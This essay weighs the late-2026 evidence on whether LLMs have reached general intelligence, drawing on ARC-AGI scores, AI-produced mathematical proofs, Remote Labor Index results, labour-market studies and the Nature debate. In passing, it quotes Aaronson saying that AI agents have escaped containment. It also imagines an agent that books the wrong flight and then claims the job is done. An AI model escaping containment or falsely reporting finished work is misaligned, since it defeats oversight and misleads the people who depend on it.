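| December 2025 | | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | |
| March 2026 | | | 0.51% |
| 9 July 2026 | 98.5% (Claude Fable 5) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 7.78% (GPT-5.6) |
| 24 July 2026 | 98.5% | 92.5% | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 2 September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 99.95% (GPT-6) |
| 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The table gives the best score by a commercial model at each date. A blank means the test didn't exist yet or the sources used here give no figure. The scores since June 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The early scores come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes, and the March figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

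Between 2020 and 2024, AI companies made their models vastly larger but gained only five points on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet was right that this kind of scaling wasn't working. Then OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering. The first, o1-preview, scored about 20 per cent in September 2024. Three months later o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a surprising step and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. In 2025 he still said that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization", which is compatible with o3's success. But anyone who had told the public in 2023 that LLMs couldn't solve such puzzles would have been proved wrong within two years.

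AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3 much faster. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts at the games by two leading models, both of which had scored below half a per cent. Their most common failure was noticing what a button did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus 4.7 had seen both actions by its sixth move but never connected them. GPT-5.5 mistook it for a game about falling sand. The models also mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and sometimes won a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next one. From these failures, it would have been reasonable to conclude that they couldn't build a model of an unfamiliar world.

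The test setup was part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) returns to cd82, a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history instead of losing it, the same model solved all six levels. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. With this harness, existing Claude models scored 99 per cent on the public games without changes to their weights.

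Astra did much of this by itself, using shorthand it made up for each game's rules. ARC Prize reports that when Astra could also run programs, it built small libraries, such as one for a maze game with separate tools for navigation, combat and predicting the guards' movements. ARC Prize accepts that Astra can form a model of an unfamiliar environment and use it to reach a goal.

In December 2025, before the games came out, ARC Prize thought they would require new ideas. It's hard to say whether ARC Prize was right, since OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained Astra and people can disagree about whether better memory is a new idea, but nobody had to abandon LLMs.

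AI companies may also have prepared their models for the test. ARC Prize suspected this of the first two versions, because Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the puzzles' colours when the prompt had given it only numbers. Chollet and colleagues argued that such models can reason only about subjects their training has covered well. If companies trained models on thousands of generated games like those in ARC-AGI-3, practice explains some of the rise since July. Practice would not as easily explain Zeng and colleagues' result, because the models they used had done badly without the harness.

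### Original ideas

In February 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues gave two reasons not to be impressed by reports that LLMs had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they argued that the models were mainly searching through existing techniques and recombining them quickly. They also pointed out that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

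The second reason no longer held by the end of the year, because mathematicians had not neglected the next problems to be solved. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the version of the Navier–Stokes problem with an external force on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem since 2000. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of further results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote that they included almost all the major open problems in the field. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

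The claim about recombination held up better, at least at first. The Navier–Stokes solution built on an approach by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and cost at least 15 million dollars in computing, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two of the October solutions, which was to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The two problems were almost unrelated, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The models had reused a known technique in places where nobody else had thought to try it. Sauer also repeated the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. A standard of originality that excludes recombination at this level would also exclude most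 of what human mathematicians publish.

The Unique Games Conjecture is a stronger counterexample. It dates from 2002 and concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems in a reasonable time. OpenAI proved it as part of the October release. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found a completely new construction in the proof. Quattrociocchi and colleagues may well have described the systems of early 2026 accurately, but as a claim about what LLMs can do, "mostly recombination" is now wrong or too vague to test.

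OpenAI hasn't said how it chose the problems or how many attempts failed, as Henry Wilton complained in the same collection of reactions. Without that information, we can't tell whether the models can usually solve a major open problem or only sometimes, but they did find a new construction.

The narrower claim that people still choose the questions has held up better. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. O'Neill makes the same distinction about AI research. When Alec Radford of OpenAI decided to train a network to predict the next word in a large body of text, DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games. No score would have led a system optimising game play to switch to text. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become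 superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, but doubts that this will make future models very different in kind.

### Which deficits remain?

At the end of 2026, the clearest remaining deficit is the one Ruth started with. No company has shown a model that learns a job over months and keeps what it learned without losing other skills. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, since a game ends within a few hours. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 81.2 per cent, on ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. So even over a few hours, deciding what to remember is harder for models than using a complete record.

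Current systems also still lack physical skill and reliability on work that is hard to check. ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence about either, because its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Choosing worthwhile questions remains mostly a human job, although few people have tried to measure it. Current systems can probably now learn a new task from a few examples, at least in puzzles and games, but they still need large amounts of training data.

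All of these claims are about what systems lack now. The stronger claim, that LLMs can't acquire an ability however companies train them, has often been wrong since 2024. Critics can still make it about lasting learning or the physical world, but they should explain why the cause they propose would block the ability when earlier proposed causes didn't.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People who study the history of AI call it the "AI effect" when people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

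Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made an angry version of this complaint on 15 September 2026, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He recalls that twenty years earlier, even sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. Both had now happened. Aaronson describes a "neverending shell game" in which people claim they never doubted the latest achievement and name another that would really change their minds. His test is whether people in 2006 would have seen that month's news as the start of a runaway advance in AI, and he thinks they obviously would have.

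The usual reply is that passing the test was necessary for general intelligence, but nobody said it was sufficient. ARC Prize can say this without contradicting itself, because it wrote when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Quattrociocchi and colleagues can too, because they wrote that general intelligence would presumably bring strong benchmark results, but that such results don't establish it. They also make the opposite accusation, that people who announce AGI have moved the goalposts closer by weakening the definition.

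It is sometimes right to change the test for general intelligence after a system passes it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed he was wrong, since it could only play chess. It made sense to stop using chess as a test after that. That reason for changing the test is harder to apply to Astra, because the same model plays unfamiliar games, writes software and verifies proofs.

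If any AGI would pass ARC and other systems might fail, a pass is some evidence of AGI. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge takes the reply too far by arguing that ARC can only refute a claim to human-level intelligence. The reader says a score of 100 per cent would be "irrelevant", because companies always beat such tests by training on similar puzzles. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system is an AGI, and that any AGI would pass. If she gives other systems a 10 per cent chance of passing, a pass should raise her estimate to 71 per cent (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)). If she gives them a 90 per cent chance, her estimate should rise only to 22 per cent. In both cases, passing is necessary but not sufficient for AGI.

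The reply protects Ruth's view from the evidence if she raises her assumption from 10 per cent to 90 per cent after the result, having learned only that the system passed. If she had found out that the company trained on ten thousand copies of the games, she would have a good reason to change the number. A critic can therefore fairly call a test insufficient if they said so in advance or have since learned something about how the system passed. It also helps to say what result would be enough. A critic who calls every new proof a recombination of known techniques, but can't describe a proof that wouldn't be one, has made the claim impossible to refute.

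Sceptics can also seem to change their standards when none of them has. If one said machines couldn't play chess, another said they couldn't do mathematics and a third said they couldn't do laundry, the group seems to retreat each time a machine succeeds, even though each sceptic has been wrong at most once. The fair way to check is to follow one person's claims over time. Patel named continual learning as a missing ability in June 2025 and still did in November 2026, after changing his mind about nearly everything else.

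In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard lets him replace each test that AI beats, but it commits him to stopping when he can't find a new one. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, may not fit the standard. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can create genuinely new ideas, which most ordinary people don't find easy.

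## Why does the same result persuade one side and not the other?

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of whether AI can do paid freelance work. The best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent. Omar and Ruth both accept these figures, but Omar focuses on the rate of change, a sixteenfold rise in about a year, while Ruth focuses on the present level, at which the system still fails at most of the jobs.

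Published accounts of the test split the same way. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, summarized the first result by saying that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". When the best score reached 15.8 per cent in mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety titled its update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the same update, the Center acknowledged that all three of the Fable 5 projects it displayed fell short of finished professional work.

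### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* mainly from jobs freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 people through the freelance platform Upwork and paid them an average of 41 dollars for each past project. They also commissioned a few new projects and got permission to use others they found online. They discarded unsuitable projects and kept 240. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished work. One brief asks for a minute-long animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only the voiceover. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars.

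An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The judges average about 11 minutes and agree 94 per cent of the time, though Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

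Many of the early failures were far from acceptable. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and about 18 per cent of submissions had corrupted files. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

The test leaves out any project that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do all remote work. It also can't detect the deficit that bothers Ruth most, because every project starts from scratch and nothing an agent learns on one helps with the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviews benchmarks, marks its page on the index "Not enough info" instead of giving the test a pass or a fail.

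The scores below come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* and, for Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| System | Share completed | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
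| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

### How big was the rise?

Successes rose sixteenfold, from 6 to 99, while failures fell 40 per cent, from 234 to 141. Someone who wants to impress an audience will quote the rise in successes, and someone who wants to calm it will quote the fall in failures.

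The first figure is also fragile, because it starts from so few projects. If GPT-5 had been the starting point instead of Manus, the rise would have been 25-fold, and two projects would have accounted for the whole difference. Omar also can't extend the multiple into the future, since a score of 41.3 per cent can't grow even two and a half times without passing 100 per cent. He would do better to predict when a system will reach 80 or 95 per cent.

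Better models account for only part of the rise. In 2025, agents could spend up to 30 dollars on each project. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was allowing 50 dollars for most models and 150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It had also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Omar can fairly answer that customers can use all of these too. But if Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each success would have cost about 950 dollars, while the freelancers charged an average of 633.

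Ruth's reading overlooks that the usefulness of 41 per cent depends on how easily a client can tell good work from bad. A shop owner can reject an ugly logo in seconds, but someone who orders a floor plan may not learn of a mistake until the builder finds it.

### Best cases and worst cases

Both sides can find plenty of examples because AI systems can be jagged, with very strong and very weak abilities in one system. The business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could show his readers. In one attempt, it made a video with a twist ending, which he judged about as good as a human expert's work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He says "almost" because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

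Ruth could pick one of the RLI's architecture projects instead. The client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied a handsome picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

Best cases are useful to forecasters because something that AI can do once, with luck, is often something it does routinely a year later. Worst cases matter to employers, who have to live with them. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) illustrates the employer's concern with the task of booking a flight to Paris. The essay is a collaboration between the team behind the scenario "AI 2027" and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. The two groups hold opposed views of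 the future, but both think that even at the end of 2029, AI might not reliably book the flight. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient hour but won't book you a flight to London by accident and then tell you the job is done.

People also choose between best and worst cases when they design a test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from the fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because many tasks in those fields can't justify the price of a top model. This selection is sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI but poor for measuring how general a system is.

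The RLI covers a wider mix of work, and the time horizon doesn't work as a measure there because longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Models failed to transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but produced in minutes digital art that would take a person hours. Omar's trend in task length may therefore hold for programming but be a poor guide to freelance work in general.

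### Fixing an issue and doing the job

Problems with construct validity are easiest to see in programming. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. Suppose an online shop's program gets delivery dates wrong in leap years. A benchmark of this kind gives the AI the code and a description of the fault, then uses automatic tests to check whether the repair works. An engineer at the shop might start with only a complaint that "the dates are weird". She has to find the fault, ask the warehouse staff what they mean by a delivery date, and decide whether a repair is worth making if the shop is about to replace the whole program.

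Narayanan and Kapoor think that even superhuman scores on such problems wouldn't mean AI could start replacing software engineers. "AI 2027" also describes a gap between benchmarks and real use but treats it as smaller.

Several results from 2026 suggest how large the gap is. Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and 15.8 per cent on the RLI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the RLI is design, video and architecture, where the model may be weaker. FrontierCode 2.0 allows a fairer comparison because it also tests programming, but by whether a change is good enough for a real project to adopt. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on it. So a newer and stronger model did much worse when the standard was closer to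 an employer's, although the problems also differ.

Epoch AI tried to measure the gap by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither they nor the four other models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, but Epoch's staff know exactly what good work looks like in these jobs, which is rarely true of people who write benchmarks.

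Hong and colleagues offer three explanations for such gaps. Benchmark designers usually want to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and companies sometimes train models for the test.

Lenient marking can mislead even when the projects are realistic. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human ones and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched theirs. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for people, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent for people. The Center for AI Safety explains that checking the work properly means opening it in professional software, which AI still does badly. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so Omar could use it to see which model is ahead, but Ruth couldn't use it to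 find out how many clients would be satisfied.

### Evidence from the economy

The economy seems a natural place to look when tests are hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox", in which AI beats people on more benchmarks every year while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly.

Freelance work shows the effects of AI early, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork acknowledged that AI was cutting into contracts worth 500 dollars or less. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of the year. The whole market fell by 19.1 per cent, so AI may not be the only cause.

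Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a smaller effect over a longer period. They followed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to LLMs, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who would get hired, and their prices became more useful.

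These losses began before AI could do much of the work alone. When Upwork made its statement, the best published score on the RLI was about 4 per cent. But a client who uses ChatGPT to write her own product descriptions doesn't need an agent that can complete a whole project, so a low score was weak evidence that freelancers had nothing to worry about.

AI adoption has also created work. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, although the average contract paid 13 per cent less. By contrast, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

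*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) links AI agents to weaker hiring at large employers. The study uses 34.8 million job advertisements from American public companies. It estimates each company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moves with the amount of work people give to agents each week. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 per cent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable programming agent, the figure was 4.73 per cent. The effect was concentrated in junior and mid-level jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones.

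Omar can take a fall in job advertisements as evidence that agents are starting to replace people. Ruth can reply that agents are replacing only the simplest work, or that managers have stopped hiring because they expect agents to improve. You can't tell from job advertisements alone whether the agents do the work well.

Omar and Ruth can also both explain why the effects aren't larger. Omar expects a lag, because companies need time to change their software, contracts and habits. Ruth thinks companies would move faster if the models were better. In its labour market research, Anthropic accepts that either could explain why people use AI for fewer tasks than it could theoretically help with. Its example is authorising repeat prescriptions. An LLM could speed this up, but Anthropic hasn't seen anyone use Claude for it. The obstacle could be the law, the pharmacy's software or the need for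 a pharmacist to check everything.

Timing could help separate the two explanations. If the delay is mostly due to slow adoption, companies should keep finding new uses for a model long after its release. If weak capability is the problem, use should jump when a better model comes out. Tsyvinski's larger figure after Claude Code 2.0 fits the second pattern better, though one release isn't much evidence.

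### How far should a result move you?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that on the fast view, AI will be able to do most remote jobs by 2030, and that on the slow view it won't. Someone who starts with an even chance of each should calculate:

chance of the fast view after a result = p(fast) ÷ (p(fast) + p(slow))

The probabilities in the table are invented. Here p(fast) is the probability of the result if the fast view is true, and p(slow) is its probability if the slow view is true. "Messy work" means something like running a small firm's customer inbox for a month without help.

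| Result | p(fast) | p(slow) | Chance of the fast view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark saturates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| AI succeeds at messy work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| AI fails at messy work | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |

A benchmark saturates when the top systems score so close to its maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. In the joint essay, both groups expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, so neither side should change its view when one does. Slow economic change shouldn't change Omar's or Ruth's view either, since both expected it, though for different reasons.

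People who agree on how likely a result is under each hypothesis can still disagree widely after seeing it, because they started with different beliefs. If Omar started at 90 per cent and Ruth at 10, a success at messy work would raise him to 96 and her to 25. Both would move in the same direction, Ruth by more.

It is harder when they disagree about the probabilities themselves. Suppose both start at 50 per cent and the AI runs the inbox successfully. Omar uses the numbers in the table and moves to 75. Ruth thinks a company can train a model for almost any job if it collects enough examples, even if the slow view is right, so she sets p(slow) at 0.5 and moves only to 55. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and another success of the same kind would move them further apart.

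Ruth and Omar could make progress by testing another implication of Ruth's assumption. If the model succeeded because it had trained on thousands of practice inboxes, it should struggle with a job for which no company had collected examples, such as running the allotment society's waiting list. The result would be hard for Ruth to explain if the model succeeded, and awkward for Omar if it failed.

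### The reaction to GPT-5

Many people were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after months of hype. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) noticed a surge of interest in "AI as Normal Technology" and suspected that some of the new readers had changed their minds about where AI was heading because of this one product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this "strange", even though it brought them readers, and ask how good these readers' evidence was to begin with if a single update could change their view of the whole trajectory.

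They also thought that the new readers had misunderstood the essay as predicting that AI's abilities would stop growing. It predicts that the effects on society will be slow even if the abilities grow quickly, because people and institutions take time to adapt. Whether a new model disappoints or impresses is therefore no reason to believe or doubt the essay. In their account, OpenAI had put its effort into making GPT-5 easier to use. ChatGPT now chose automatically when to use a slower "thinking" model. Hardly anyone had been using these models before, and their use rose sharply.

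Bayes' rule mostly supports people who barely changed their minds after GPT-5. Suppose a release that modest had a probability of 0.4 if the fast view was right and 0.6 if the slow view was. Someone who gave the fast view a 50 per cent chance should then have lowered it to 40 per cent, which is a small change. People who took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was ending were wrong. It completed 4 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), and Fable 5.2 completed 99 about fifteen months after GPT-5's release.

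But small changes add up. If ten independent releases each favoured the fast view by 0.6 to 0.4, someone who began at 50 per cent should end at about 98. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this conclusion only if better models are about equally likely on both views, which is plausible for benchmark scores but less so for work that customers pay for. They accept a similar point, writing that their claims about slow adoption would come under much more strain if agents became capable enough to transform a field. They wanted to use their own leaderboard of AI agents to warn of this.

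## Has AGI already arrived?

Two disputes in 2026 show that people can look at much the same systems and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In February, two groups of academics published opposite views in *Nature* on whether the LLMs of the time qualified. In September, the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. The foundation whose test Astra had just saturated would not agree.

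### The case for yes

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, however well they calculate. They say a general system needs breadth across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and strong performance in each.

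Chen and colleagues use a form of inference to the best explanation. If you come home to a wet street and dripping trees, you conclude that it rained, because nothing else explains them as well. They say, as quoted by Daily Nous, that we "do not attempt to peer inside their heads" when we judge whether other people understand something. We talk to a new colleague and watch her solve problems, and after a while her intelligence explains what we have seen better than luck would. No single test settles the question, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

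Erika Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues thought the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers by February, and that the third was a higher standard than we apply to people, since hardly anyone makes such a breakthrough. The mathematical results of the autumn have since given LLMs some claim to the third tier as well.

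Evidence for the lowest tier comes from a Turing test reported in March 2025, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. This is an odd kind of success, because judges who find a machine more human than actual people are probably relying on the wrong clues.

Chen and colleagues also say that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, working like a human brain or surpassing people, because no individual person does all of that.

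Some who argue that AGI has arrived answer several objections by asking whether people would meet the same standard. LLMs state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories and biases and are still intelligent. LLMs need enormous amounts of training data, but a chess master who took ten years to become one can play as well as one who took a year. LLMs have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only from its radio messages, and Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

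Chen and colleagues answer critics who say that LLMs have no model of the world by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They concede that LLMs don't set their own goals, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start them. But they compare an LLM to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately whenever asked, and say that such an oracle would count as intelligent.

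Some of these answers are better than others. A reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers are shaky, while an LLM's errors are much harder to predict. The chess answer is right about chess, but a generally intelligent player also has to be able to learn new games. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better. Another Daily Nous reader, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then call it bias to include tasks that need a body. They could reply that physical movement isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions.

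Ruth wouldn't be satisfied either. According to Erika Johnson, Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand "instant learning", which we don't require of individual people. But Ruth would settle for a model that had learned the filing system by the end of its second week, as almost any new clerk would have.

### The case for no

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied with a short letter to *Nature* and a longer version online. They first object that people can game benchmarks. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They argue that companies increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on close imitations because more money now depends on the scores. They also cite medical research in which models became unstable when the questions changed slightly but stayed accurate after losing key inputs,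 so the models probably weren't using those inputs to begin with.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue mainly that similar behaviour can have different causes. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that they had trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning.

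The pigeon example supports their argument less than it seems to. We know from a pigeon's behaviour that it isn't generally intelligent, since it can't do a crossword, plan a holiday or do almost anything else that people do. Chen and colleagues could accept the example and reply that if one test is misleading, we need more tests of more kinds. They could say the same about the experiment on news sources, in which people withheld judgement when the evidence was thin and LLMs didn't. The researchers found that difference by examining the LLMs' behaviour beyond their final ratings.

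*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is about Centaur, an LLM that researchers trained further on more than ten million decisions by people in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and some researchers have taken it as a model of how people think. But LLMs without that training, given only information about how each task was structured, matched people about as well. If systems trained so differently match people about equally well, you can't tell from the match whether any of them works as a person does.

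Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some people now use it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do paid work. The history only partly supports this. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example of the older standard, but that measure counts only rewards, so it is as behavioural as anything in Chen and colleagues' article. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest, was also about practical tasks like running factories and fighting wars.

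Their argument is stronger on novelty, which Legg and Hutter did care about. In February it was fair to say that LLMs were unreliable in unfamiliar situations and struggled with long tasks. Astra has since learned unfamiliar games and finished week-long tasks, so both complaints are weaker now. The complaints that LLMs lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks have held up better.

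### Is behaviour enough?

Both sides accept that LLMs' answers often match people's. Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from a wide enough range of matching answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the processes behind it support judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation.

One practical reason to refuse that step is that the system's method, like that of the imaginary office system Deskmate, may fail on tasks nobody tested. This worry shrinks as the tests get broader, and it should vanish if nobody can find a failure after years of looking. Most of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues write expresses this practical worry.

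Some philosophers have an objection to the claim that AGI has arrived that no test could remove. Tim Maudlin gave the classic version in the comments on Daily Nous. It involves a hypothetical table that lists every conversation anyone could type, with a sensible reply next to each. A machine that only looked up the replies would pass any typed test, but the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who filled in the table.

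Nobody could build such a machine, because with 26 letters and a space there are about 10^1,431 possible messages of 1,000 characters (27^1,000), and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin thinks this is irrelevant. Once we accept that an unintelligent machine could give the right answers, it's an open question how small that machine could be, and he thinks LLMs show that it can be small enough to build.

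But size matters more than he allows. The table needs no intelligence because somebody has already worked out every answer. An LLM that runs on a few racks of chips can't have stored them all, so it must work most of them out somehow. The example of the table doesn't settle the dispute over whether that process counts as intelligence.

Maudlin has a stronger argument about evidence. In a grocery shop, you can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If you knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations and that some were on the shelves, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers trained LLMs to produce human-like text, so fluent text is weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than in a person. Holding machines to a different standard here takes account of how they were trained, though Chen and colleagues call it bias.

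This argument is strong for conversation but much weaker for new discoveries. OpenAI's model can't have imitated a human proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because none existed.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects inference to the best explanation altogether. He argues that nobody weighs evidence to decide whether the stage magicians Penn and Teller do real magic, because we already know they use sleight of hand. In his view, computers can only simulate intelligence because they process symbols by their physical properties and not by their meanings. He compares Chen and colleagues' definition to defining gold as a yellowish metal, which would also count pyrite as gold.

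If Feser is right, nothing an AI system does could ever count as evidence that it is intelligent. This protects his view from contrary evidence but makes it useless for predicting what AI systems will do. As one reader commented under his essay, computers that could do any human job or make revolutionary discoveries would have massive consequences, whether or not they were "really" intelligent.

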